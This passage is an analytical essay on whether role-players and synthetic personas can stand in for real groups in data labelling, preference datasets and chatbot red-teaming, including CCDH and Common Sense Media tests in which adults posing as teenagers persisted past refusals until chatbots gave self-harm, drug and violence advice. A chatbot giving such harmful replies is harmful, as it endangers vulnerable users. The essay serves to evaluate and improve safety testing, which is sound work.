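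Researchers can't be sure in advance which characteristics matter. *Who and What?* (2026) analyzed Pei and Jurgens's data and a second dataset on harmful language, and found that no single characteristic of the raters reliably predicted their ratings in either one. Most of the reliable effects came from the wording of the text. In the second dataset, however, a combination of age and political ideology had a strong effect. Researchers may therefore learn little about a rater from a label such as "over 65" unless they also know her politics.

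Politics had a clearer effect on how raters labeled posts about an American election. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), the association between raters' ideology and whether they labeled a post "speculation" was 0.27, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). For party affiliation, it was 0.17. Raters further to the right were also somewhat more likely to label posts as hate speech, so anyone playing a conservative as less bothered by hate speech would have reversed the difference.

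### What the writer felt

For some labels, such as the emotion expressed in a post, one particular person knows the answer. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions they had expressed in their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers then read each post and marked what they thought its author was expressing. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

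Li and colleagues scored the readers with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the emotions a reader marked that the author had also marked, and recall is the share of the author's emotions that the reader found. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an author marks joy, love and optimism, and a reader marks joy and pride, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. A perfect match scores 1.

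Readers who shared the author's demographics averaged 0.30 and the others 0.28, a statistically significant but very small difference. When Li and colleagues took the majority answer of each set of three readers, the gap looked much bigger, with medians of 0.29 for similar readers and 0 for dissimilar ones. A score of 0 means that the majority didn't pick any of the author's emotions, which happens easily when two of three people have to choose the same item from a long list. The averages for individual readers give a better idea of how much one similar stranger knows.

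Both kinds of reader usually did well when the author used a word such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts with few clues, such as one that introduced a pet dove named Toki with a smiley, which its author had labeled as love, excitement and optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Some authors may have labeled their posts carelessly, so the readers' true accuracy could be somewhat higher, but this would affect both kinds of reader.

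Sharing an author's age, gender and race evidently helps a reader only a little in understanding what the author meant. Language models, which share none of these traits with the author, did better than both groups of readers. Their average F1 across the emotions was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for the majority answers of similar readers and 0.28 for those of dissimilar readers. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely improved their results.

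### Is it enough to share a label?

The figures on offensive comments support the same conclusion as the study of emotions. Agreement between two Democrats about what offended them was 0.176, while agreement between an Independent's prediction and a Democrat's own label was 0.183. So for a single comment, a randomly chosen Democrat's label matched another Democrat's no better than an Independent's prediction did.

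Recruiting members of the group still helps when researchers average many answers. The individual quirks of randomly chosen Democrats cancel out in the average, while an error that outsiders share remains. On abortion, Republicans and Independents shared a nearly useless belief about Democrats, and recruiting more of them would not have corrected it.

The members also have to be drawn from across the group. On the news comments, the most common answers of Democratic women agreed with those of all other raters at only 0.085, compared with 0.321 for Democrats as a whole. Recruiting only a few Democratic men would not have revealed this. Pandita and colleagues suggest recruiting more women than men among Democratic raters, because the women's answers varied more. If the company in the earlier example hired three churchgoers from one congregation, they could all answer sincerely and still misrepresent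 churchgoers in general.

Group membership matters differently when the question is about lived experience. A woman who says what being a woman is like for her is reporting something she knows, even if most women would say something else. Someone imitating a woman could write the same words by luck, but wouldn't be reporting their own experience.

Being close to a group doesn't give someone the authority to speak for it. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism. Parents and caretakers who speak for autistic people may press for medical treatment, while autistic people have asked for accommodations and less stigma. Parents and caretakers may know the person well and want to help, but they answer partly from their own point of view.

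Members also bring up complications that a stereotype leaves out. One non-binary member in the study identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they". Another wrote about misconceptions over who qualifies as non-binary. A role-player could include such details only if she already knew that people disagree about them. Otherwise, she might naturally guess that others keep ignoring non-binary people's "they" and "them" pronouns.

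### Why toxicity labels were easier

When someone labels a message for toxicity, she finds most of what she needs in the text. Members and outsiders read the same words and recognize the same swearing, and they have only a few labels to choose from. Where the groups mostly agree, an imitator who ignores the persona will usually give the same answer as a member. This probably explains much of why Wang and colleagues found the smallest differences in these tasks. Because the tasks left little room for error, this result doesn't show that the imitators understood the group.

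Offering only a few possible answers doesn't prevent mistakes when the groups really disagree or when outsiders expect them to. The abortion comments also had few possible labels, but outsiders' predictions for Democrats were nearly worthless.

An open question about someone's life is harder because it gives the imitator almost nothing to work from. She has to decide which events matter and how much weight to give them, and her idea of the group affects each decision. Her errors are also easier to see, because anyone can read an essay that dwells on hardship and ask members of the group whether it sounds right, whereas a wrong toxicity label looks the same as a correct one.

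A high overall match between the crowdworker and real churchgoers could therefore mislead the company with fifty pairs of chatbot replies. Suppose that nearly everyone prefers the same reply on 40 pairs, and that churchgoers differ from most people on the other ten, which are the reason for using a persona. A crowdworker who is right on all 40 but on only three of the ten would match the churchgoers' usual choice 86 percent of the time. She might have scored 80 percent by simply choosing the replies she liked.

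## Role-players as the check on datasets of invented people

High agreement is even easier to misread when nobody in the comparison belongs to the target group. For *PERSONA*, Castricato and colleagues invented 1,586 people and attached 200 pairs of chatbot answers to each, for a total of 317,200 pairs. To check that the language model GPT-4 could stand in for these people, they had human role-players imitate some of them too, and measured how often the role-players and GPT-4 made the same choice.

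### How GPT-4 made the pairs

The researchers built the synthetic personas by sampling some attributes from census records of real Americans, then had GPT-4 remove the roughly 8.5 percent of profiles that contradicted themselves. They generated personality scores from published frequencies, drew quirks and core values from a list they had compiled by hand, and had GPT-4 fill in open-ended details such as lifestyle. Each profile combines real census answers with traits that nobody reported having. One of the two profiles printed in full describes a ten-year-old girl from California who hums while concentrating and believes in fairness and kindness.

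The questions came from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' 2024 collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Castricato and colleagues dropped anything very short or without a question mark, then had GPT-4 drop questions people were unlikely to disagree on, which left 3,868 of 8,011.

GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing a profile, as if for the "representative" user. It then read the persona's profile, criticized its answer from the persona's point of view and rewrote it. If the retired churchgoer had asked about couples living together before marriage, the first answer might have been a balanced list and the second might have leaned toward marriage. The second answer couldn't have mentioned her church, because the instructions barred direct references to the profile.

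The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. To test this assumption, the researchers had GPT-4, which had written both answers, play the personas and choose between them. It picked the rewritten answer 96 percent of the time.

The rewriting instructions given to GPT-4 also described every persona as liking short answers and hating long ones, and required the revision to be shorter than the original. If GPT-4 followed them, the "preferred" answer is the shorter one in almost every pair. A chatbot trained on these pairs may mostly learn to be brief.

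### What the 80 participants did

Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They assigned each of 20 personas to four participants, who saw only that persona and answered ten questions. They took the majority answer of three participants to each question, keeping the fourth as a spare in case they had to exclude someone. The comparison with the models therefore uses 200 majority answers.

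Participants had to explain every choice, and the instructions tied a bonus to these explanations. This may have encouraged stereotyping, because the profile was the only evidence a participant could cite. "She's a Democrat, so she would want the answer about the environment" looks like a better explanation than "She was tired and liked the friendlier one," although real people often choose for reasons like the second.

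The researchers report that Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If the two answers appeared in random order, chance agreement was 50 percent, and these values mean that GPT-4 and the participants made the same choice on eight or nine questions out of ten. With only ten questions per persona, one extra disagreement lowers kappa by 0.2.

Their account of the results is also inconsistent. They say in one paragraph that GPT-4 agreed closely with the participants, but in the next they rank it below Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large and describe its accuracy as lower. In a figure caption, they list Llama 3 70B among the models with the highest agreement and, in the same sentence, group it with GPT-4 as having "relatively low accuracy". GPT-4 could have scored well and still come third, but Llama 3 70B can't belong in both groups. It would be a mistake to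 rely on the figure of 0.6 to 0.8 until someone recalculates it. The researchers also plotted how well the participants agreed with one another, which would be the natural comparison, but they give no number for it in the text.

### Why the check is circular

Castricato and colleagues conclude that the study validates the personas' fidelity, and they call the resulting benchmark "human verified". Even if the kappas are correct, that conclusion doesn't follow, because the participants and GPT-4 had the same profile and no other information about the person. Nobody asked a real person who fit the profile, so the study could not have exposed a mistake that the participants and GPT-4 shared.

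People and models seem to share some mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models the demographic details of respondents to two surveys and compared the simulated answers with the real ones.

 

One of the two surveys covered only Americans and the other covered 63 countries. The models' answers depended on demographics far more than real people's answers did. People's politics explained about 1.5 percent of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. On a task that required comparing groups, the models inflated the gaps two- to fourfold. The human role-players studied by Graham and colleagues inflated moral differences between liberals and conservatives about twofold. If a person and a model both exaggerate how Democrats differ from other people, they will usually agree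 about what a Democrat would choose.

The tailoring creates a separate problem. A participant didn't need to know what the persona would like, only to notice which answer GPT-4 had adjusted. Length alone might have been enough. Suppose that GPT-4 chose the rewritten answer 96 percent of the time in the human check too, that this answer was always the shorter one, and that the order was random. A participant who never read the profile and always picked the shorter answer would then have agreed with GPT-4 on 96 percent of questions, for a kappa of

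(0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92.

That is higher than the kappas reported for people trying to play the part. The participants may well have done the task conscientiously, but their agreement with GPT-4 can't show it. A simple control would be to give the same pairs to people with no profile or a different one. If they made the same choices as the participants, the profile didn't affect the result. Castricato and colleagues report no such control for their human participants.

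If the kappas hold up, the check shows that people and models given the same profile and the same two answers usually choose alike. GPT-4 was therefore neither choosing at random nor reading the profiles in a way that would baffle an ordinary reader. This is useful to a developer who wants a repeatable test of whether a chatbot can adapt an answer to a written description. Castricato and colleagues caution that the feedback may not perfectly mimic real preferences.

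### Starting from real people instead

Researchers can avoid this circularity by describing real people and comparing the predictions made from those descriptions with the people's actual answers. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, did this with members of a Dutch survey panel. They gave language models pre-2023 information about 500 of them and had the models predict the same people's answers to later questions.

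With no information about the respondent, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 47.8 percent of the time. Thirty-four background facts, such as age, income and household type, raised this to 50.7 percent. A summary of the person's earlier survey answers raised it to 52.1 percent, and adding the most relevant earlier answers word for word raised it to 53.1 percent, a total gain of about five percentage points. If Jia and colleagues had compared the model only with human readers of the same profiles, they could have found high agreement and missed how little the profiles helped.

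Human role-players could take the same test. A company could write profiles of a few dozen real churchgoers, with their permission, and see whether its crowdworkers predict each churchgoer's choices better with the profile than without it.

### Raters who couldn't play the part

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Castricato and colleagues in a small pilot for *EMPA*, their test of emotional support. Their raters, answering as the persona, judged whether each chatbot reply showed an understanding of what the persona meant, felt emotionally attuned, and offered concrete help.

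The raters disagreed substantially. Zhang and colleagues report that the raters struggled most with personas from unfamiliar worlds, such as elite climbing or rare diseases, and with extreme temperaments, such as profound self-loathing. In these cases the ratings became "stereotype-driven role-play". The raters' own values and moods also affected their scores, and individual raters' scoring drifted over time. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not treat the ratings as ground truth.

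This was a sensible decision, although little evidence supports it. They publish no agreement figure, and they had no real climbers or patients whose answers could show that the raters were relying on stereotypes. Disagreement alone could also mean the instructions were vague.

The difference between the two projects probably comes more from the tasks than from the raters. The participants in *PERSONA* could agree without much insight because choosing between a generic answer and a tailored one is easy. The *EMPA* raters' uncertainty showed because they had the hard task of rating how comforted a stranger would feel.

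Zhang and colleagues tested whether their automatic scoring responded to changes in the persona, instead of using human ratings. They kept 251 chatbot replies fixed and reversed some of the persona's emotional priorities, which should have made the replies less suitable. The score fell in 72.5 percent of cases. The scoring therefore depends on the persona, but a system with a crude model of people could pass the same test.

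### Datasets built from people's own views

Other researchers have asked people what they themselves prefer, or have at least started from what they said about their values.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | People behind it | Comparisons | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PERSONA* | Assumed: the tailored answer wins | None | 317,200 | 1 |
| PRISM | People choosing for themselves | 1,500 | 27,172 | 75 |
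| Community Alignment | People choosing for themselves | 3,603 | 233,319 | 5 |
| *PLURAL* | Language models, working from people's survey answers | 2,000 | About 500,000 | 20 |

PRISM has the wider reach of the two datasets in which people chose for themselves, but most countries contributed very few participants. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that more than 40 percent of participants came from the United States or Britain and over 65 percent were White. Nine lived in India and one in Brazil. Only one person judged each prompt, so it is hard to separate differences between people from differences between the questions they asked.

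In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) present Community Alignment, a dataset they collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They told annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and ignore what the company or anyone else might value, which is almost the reverse of a persona task. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on the same answers differ.

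This kind of data is expensive. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They first completed ten training tasks, and the researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. At the top rate, hiring a hundred churchgoers for an hour each would cost the company $9,000 before fees, which is a lot for fifty pairs but not impossible.

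Despite the money spent, some groups were poorly covered. People over 55 made up about 12 percent of the 672 American annotators, or some 82 people, and 4 percent of the Indian ones. They had so much trouble with the software that they needed help over live video calls. About 77 percent of the Americans had at least a college-level education. All annotators needed some English, even those who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese. The researchers built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education, and they warn against treating the subsets as fully representative. A company looking for retired churchgoers in farming towns might find only a handful among these annotators.

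Asking real people also fails if they want none of the answers offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every reply is secular, the believers' choices won't show what they would have liked. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets included one reflecting traditional values. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

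*PERSONA*'s method has an advantage here because rewriting an answer for each persona produces variety that ordinary sampling lacks. The company could have a model write replies for an imagined churchgoer and then let real churchgoers choose among them. A stereotyped reply would do little harm because the churchgoers could reject it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Preferences varied widely within each country, and the two broad value dimensions they examined explained little of the difference between countries. A persona card with only the word "Brazilian" would therefore give a role-player very little information about that person's preferences.

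### Preferences inferred from a survey

*PLURAL* reaches more countries by reusing interviews from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. For each of 2,000 respondents, language models used the person's demographic details and answers to generate situations in which someone might ask a chatbot for advice, each with one reply that the respondent should like and one that they shouldn't. *PLURAL* reports a total of about 500,000 examples, although five per respondent for each of 41 groups of questions would come to 410,000.

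The values come from real respondents, but those respondents never saw the replies. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the "preferred" reply advises against it. Someone who disapproves of unofficial strikes in an interview might feel differently after watching a colleague get hurt.

Agarwal and colleagues read 50 examples and judged 98 percent of them faithful to the survey answers, but this doesn't show whether the respondents would agree with the advice. They also trained a program to guess a respondent's country. It was right 89.4 percent of the time from the survey answers and 78.0 percent from the generated examples, compared with 20 percent by chance. The generated examples clearly kept some national differences. But exaggerating those differences would make the guessing easier, so this test can't rule out caricature.

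In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people compared replies from chatbots with and without this training and said which was more typical of values in their country. The estimated chance that they would pick the *PLURAL*-trained model over the untrained one was 66 percent. The evaluators also said which reply matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report those answers because they considered the sample too small to represent a country. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men. Their judgments of what is typical in India depend on how well they know people unlike themselves, as a role-player's do.

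### Correcting role-played labels with a few real ones

A company that can't afford to collect every label from the target group may still be able to collect some. It can use these to estimate how far off the role-players are on average and correct for it.

Suppose role-players rate 10,000 chatbot replies for how well they would suit retired churchgoers, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 4.1. The company picks 200 of these replies at random and has a different churchgoer rate each one. On those 200, the churchgoers' ratings are 0.5 points lower on average than the role-players'. The corrected estimate is

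average of all played ratings + average of (real − played) = 4.1 − 0.5 = 3.6.

If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1.0/√200, or about 0.07, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3.46 to 3.74. The correction removes the role-players' shared error from the average, which hiring more role-players cannot do.

The company could also discard the role-played ratings and average the 200 real ones. If real ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error would be 0.085, and the company would need 288 real ratings to reduce it to 0.07. The 10,000 role-played ratings therefore add as much precision as 88 more real ones would.

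Their value depends on the correlation *r* between real and played ratings of the same reply. If both kinds of rating have standard deviation *s*, the variance of the difference is 2*s*²(1 − *r*), which is below *s*² only when *r* is above 0.5. If *r* is below 0.5, the simple correction is less precise than using the real ratings alone. In the example, *r* is about 0.65.

The company can avoid that loss by giving the played ratings less weight. With the best weight and plenty of played ratings, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − *r*². If the correlation *r* were 0.33, as it was when people in Eyal and colleagues' study predicted their partners' opinions, the played ratings would reduce the variance as much as about 24 extra real ones. If it were 0.07, as it was when people predicted strangers' opinions, they would reduce it only as much as one extra real rating.

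Hullman and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar choice for participants simulated by language models. Some researchers adjust the simulation until its answers seem interchangeable with people's. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploration, but to confirm a hypothesis they favor combining simulated answers with human data and correcting statistically for the difference, under explicit assumptions. *PERSONA*'s human check doesn't provide data for such a correction, because its participants were also imitating the personas.

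### When the correction fails

The replies that churchgoers rate must be a random sample of all the replies. If the company sends them only the uncontroversial ones, the role-players will look more accurate than they are, and the correction will be too small. The churchgoers also need to be a fair sample of their group, not members of a single congregation. Finally, role-players and churchgoers must answer the same question on the same scale. They would be answering different questions if role-players rated what churchgoers would like and churchgoers rated what is good advice.

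The standard error of 0.07 also assumes that the 200 differences are independent. They would not be if four churchgoers rated 50 replies each, because a person who is harsh about one reply tends to be harsh about others. If two differences from the same churchgoer had a correlation of just 0.1, the 200 would carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the standard error would be 0.17.

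Even when the method works, it corrects only the average rating and leaves individual ratings unreliable. Suppose the role-players overrate replies that mention God by two points, rate all others correctly, and a quarter of the replies mention God. The average error is 0.5, as in the example. Subtracting 0.5 from every rating would fix the average, but it would leave the religious replies 1.5 points too high and make the others 0.5 points too low. A chatbot trained on these ratings would still learn to bring up God too often. The company could correct the two kinds of reply separately if it had enough real ratings of each and knew to look for this error.

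A correction also requires real people who can supply the missing answers. Nobody matches all 33 attributes of a persona in *PERSONA*, but researchers could recruit Democratic women over 70, for example, and use their answers to correct the average for the personas who fit that description. They still wouldn't know whether the retired manager who loves gardening would have liked the answers tailored to her.

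## Red-teaming and product tests under an assumed identity

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether a role-player portrays the persona accurately. If a tester posing as the retired manager asks a chatbot about her medicines and it recommends a dangerous dose, the chatbot has failed. The tester may be very unlike her, but a real retiree who typed the same words could get the same reply.

Role-play can therefore prove that a failure exists, but it can't show by itself how often real users encounter it or which other failures the testers missed. Both depend on what those users send to the chatbot, so it matters whether testers write the way the target group does.

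### One chatbot, two failure rates

In an invented example, adults posing as teenagers test a chatbot. Because they are looking for failures, most of their messages ask directly for something dangerous, whereas real teenagers mostly ask about homework and football.

| Kind of message | Harmful replies | Share of testers' messages | Share of teenagers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for something dangerous | 50% | 80% | 2% |
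| Indirect hint of distress | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Slang the testers don't know | 30% | 0% | 1% |
| Anything else | 0% | 0% | 89% |

The overall rate of harmful replies is the average of the failure rates for each kind of message, weighted by that kind's share of the messages. For the testers, this is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 44 percent. For the teenagers, it is 2.9 percent. Both figures are correct, but a newspaper that reported the testers' rate as the risk to teenagers would overstate that risk about fifteenfold.

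The testers' figures could also mislead the developers about what to fix. If the developers made the chatbot refuse every direct request, the rate of harmful replies would fall from 44 to 4 percent for the testers, but only from 2.9 to 1.9 percent for the teenagers. More than half of the harmful replies that teenagers get are answers to messages that hint at distress. The testers would also never find the problem with slang, however many messages they sent.

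The test can even rank two chatbots in the wrong order. Suppose a rival fails on 10 percent of direct requests and 40 percent of hints, and is otherwise identical to the first chatbot. It looks much safer in the test, where it fails 16 percent of the time and the first fails 44 percent. But it gives teenagers harmful replies more often, 3.7 percent of the time compared with 2.9 percent for the first.

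If testers send *n* independent messages and get no harmful replies, the 95 percent upper limit for the true rate of harmful replies is about 3/*n*, so 300 harmless replies suggest a rate below 1 percent. But that limit applies only to messages like the ones they sent.

A low failure rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots. With that many users, a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 would still happen regularly, and some kinds of harm are unacceptable even once.

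### Who attacks and who judges

To prove that a failure exists, someone must also judge that the reply was harmful. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave this job to members of the group that a reply might harm. In January 2024, they had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a Google chatbot and try to make it break its safety rules.

A program wrote each tester's instructions by combining up to five elements: the rule to break, how hard to push, a purpose for using the chatbot, a topic of the tester's choice and, for some rules, a demographic group for the chatbot to demean. Testers had to pretend to have the assigned purpose, such as learning about something, but were not given a particular person to play. The combinations were meant to spread the tests evenly, because people without such instructions tend to return to the same few weaknesses.

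When a conversation targeted a group, such as Black women, Weidinger and colleagues normally sent it to two raters from that group. They reasoned that members know from experience what counts as hateful or stereotyped, and that the people affected have a stronger claim to decide what offends them. The second reason would hold even if outsiders could predict members' judgments perfectly.

To see whether the matching mattered, they also had outsiders rate some of the conversations. Members said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases, and outsiders said so in 39 percent. (The text of the paper gives 30 percent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39.) The difference was clear for hate speech, where the rates were 50 and 41 percent. For stereotypes they were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

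Members were stricter than outsiders, and they more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass. An outsider told to be more sensitive on the group's behalf might therefore flag more conversations without flagging the same ones members do.

Weidinger and colleagues expected members of a group to know the stereotypes about it best, so they assigned half of the attacks on each group to members and half to outsiders. Members got the chatbot to break the targeted rule 26 percent of the time and outsiders 29 percent, not a significant difference. One would expect this if anyone could find the chatbot's failures. But similar success rates can come from quite different conversations, so the result doesn't show that members and outsiders found the same failures.

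### Tests and complaints

Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with ones that real users had flagged for undesirable chatbot behavior. They added two older red-teaming collections, one from the AI company Anthropic and one from a public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, and used software to sort everything into 20 themes.

Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the conversations that real users flagged, but only about 1 percent of the STAR conversations and an even smaller share of the other two collections. Software and image analysis made up another 13 percent of the flagged conversations and none of the STAR conversations. Gender and race bias was the theme of 25 percent of the STAR conversations but 2 percent of the flagged ones.

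Some of this gap is deliberate, since the STAR instructions concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes. User complaints are also an imperfect record of harm, because users flag things that aren't dangerous, such as bad code or a needless refusal, and may not notice a subtle stereotype. But nobody could use any of the three red-teaming collections to estimate what usually goes wrong for users, and Weidinger and colleagues themselves say that red-teaming needs to cover more real-world failures.

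The testers and raters also came from a narrow part of the population. All lived in the United States, and only 1 percent were 65 or over, so a company concerned about retired churchgoers would have found about three people of the right age.

### What personas add to the range of tests

If testers keep returning to the same ideas, giving them different people to play might help. Deng, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple tried this in *Persona Teaming* (2025), with a language model in place of the human tester. The model rewrote a set of test prompts from the point of view of a persona. Some personas were experts in manipulation and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor.

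They scored variety from 0 to 1, and prompts with fewer words in common scored higher. The score was 0.61 without personas and about 0.5 with a single expert persona. It was 0.67 when the model invented new ordinary users as it went along.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six chatbots and got a similar rise for invented ordinary users, from 0.59 to 0.67. They attribute the lower variety of prompts from fixed expert personas to the prompts all sharing details of the same character. The invented users barely raised the share of attempts that drew unsafe replies, from 15.3 to 16.0 percent.

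Variety helps find failures, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. A model could write a thousand prompts that share no words and still not produce one that a real yoga instructor would send. The researchers concede that the personas can be stereotypical.

In 2026 they also watched 11 professional AI testers write their own personas. All but one wrote about themselves at least once, usually mentioning hobbies, background or work. When they invented a character, they tended to give it expertise and special skills, such as a spy who spoke three languages.

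The testers were more reluctant to push toward harmful content when they wrote in the first person. One said it "felt too close and I kept pulling back". Writing about an invented character gave the testers enough distance to go further. Deng and colleagues see a conflict between protecting testers and keeping tests realistic, because the invented characters may have little to do with how people really use chatbots.

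This suggests that role-played tests can err in opposite directions. A tester who speaks as herself may stop sooner than a desperate or malicious user would and miss a failure, while one playing a fictional villain may find failures that ordinary people almost never meet. The study had 11 participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it can only suggest this. It also did not measure how much either kind of persona differed from real users.

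One participant also noticed that most of the model's prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members speaking. Another said that how a team should use personas depends on whether it is looking for weaknesses to deliberate attack or for problems in everyday use. Deng and colleagues recommend reporting which personas failed to draw out harm as well as which succeeded, because readers can't calculate a success rate without the failures.

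### Testers who guess what users are like

Professional red-teamers could reduce the guesswork by studying users first, but few seem to do so. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved testing AI systems for harm, and few said they used research on users to decide which harms to look for.

Some interviewees stood in for users. One researcher said he tried to take the user's perspective when he thought up questions. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the interviewees gave vague and varied answers, including teenagers, shoppers and people who are easily misled. The interviewees' average age was 26, and only two were women.

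One company did recruit actual users, but it chose especially aggressive ones to act as attackers. That may be a sensible way to find failures, but it is poorly suited to learning what happens to everyone else.

Experts can misjudge users too. The psychologists who advised a team building a chatbot for psychological therapy knew patients, but had less idea how people behave with a chatbot. The team used questionnaires that work well in clinics, but many users were confused or annoyed to get them from a machine, and the team had to shorten them.

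These accounts come from one country, and 15 interviews can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. Ren and colleagues also found reasons for the practice that have little to do with testers' attitudes. Testing often began only after the product was finished, when there was little time to study users and bad news was unwelcome.

### Adults with teenage accounts

In some of the most widely reported tests of chatbots, adults posed as teenagers. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers invented three 13-year-olds: a girl with depression, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. They registered a ChatGPT account for each, giving 13 as the age, and wrote 20 prompts per persona based on earlier research and reporting. They talked to the chatbot as each teenager for up to two hours and kept trying when it refused.

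ChatGPT gave at least one harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts. It gave advice about self-injury within two minutes of registration. The researchers recorded their screens. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). This is strong evidence that the safeguards could fail for an account registered to a child.

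The two-minute figure is easier to misread because it measures how quickly an adult with a prepared list reached a harmful answer. A real 13-year-old might take weeks to raise the subject, or might never raise it.

The report's best-known figure, 53 percent, came from tests through a programming interface for developers, not from the teenage accounts. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the model 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful. According to the headline of Vilcarino (2025), *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, however, AI gave the supposed teenager harmful advice "half the time". Even if the figure had come from the accounts, it would have meant half of the answers to prompts that the researchers wrote to find failures.

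The 1,200 answers are also less informative than 1,200 independent answers would be, because repeating a prompt mostly gave the same result. Twenty-four of the prompts never produced a harmful answer, so the other 36 must have done so about 89 percent of the time. With independent answers, the standard error of the 53 percent figure would be 1.4 points. Treating each prompt as one observation makes it at least 5.6 points, and even that assumes the prompts were a random sample of what such teenagers ask.

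A fixed list of questions is better suited to comparing versions of a chatbot, though here the published figures conflict. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in May 2026, the Center said the same questions drew harmful answers from GPT-5 53 percent of the time, up from 43 percent for the older model. But *Fake Friend* had put the older model at 53 percent, which would mean the newer one was no worse.

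The Center's next large test was about violence. In late 2025, researchers working with CNN posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios with ten chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they used accounts in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 answers. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of the tests, according to slides from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026). Anthropic's Claude did best.

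Hardly any 13-year-old boys are planning a massacre, so we can learn almost nothing about ordinary teenage use from these percentages. That matters less here than it does for diet advice, because a single real case could be catastrophic. Comparing the chatbots is also informative, because if one can usually refuse, the makers of the others can't claim that refusal is technically impossible.

### Scenarios from the clinic

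Common Sense Media, an American organization that rates media for families, has run similar tests with psychiatrists from Stanford. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Character.AI pointed to new safety features, while the companies behind two other companion chatbots, Nomi and Replika, replied that their products were for adults only. Their reply disputes how many minors could encounter the failures, but not that the failures happened. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that nobody knew exactly how many teenagers used such apps.

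Common Sense Media's survey *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* soon reported that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and that about a third of those users had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did. Because the respondents were real teenagers, the survey is better evidence of how often this happens than any number of conversations with testers playing teenagers. But it counts only what the respondents noticed, and a teenager who wants a dangerous diet may be pleased to get one. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, according to a presentation by Robb.

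That same month, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The testers used teenage accounts with parental controls where the companies offered them. They based their scenarios on what the psychiatrists had learned from treating young patients, and revealed the symptoms gradually over a long conversation.

The chatbots often responded well to a single explicit message about suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations, they missed warning signs of psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions, and drifted onto side issues. Testers using a list of blunt questions would have missed these failures, much as the testers in the invented example would have underestimated the problem with hints. Clinical experience evidently helped the testers choose better tests.

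The claim that these conversations "mirror" real use is less well supported. Psychiatrists know teenagers who have reached a clinic, often after a parent has noticed something. Those teenagers may write to a chatbot late at night quite differently from how they talk to a doctor, and other teenagers never see a psychiatrist. Neither this assessment nor *Fake Friend* describes comparing the testers' messages with real teenagers' messages.

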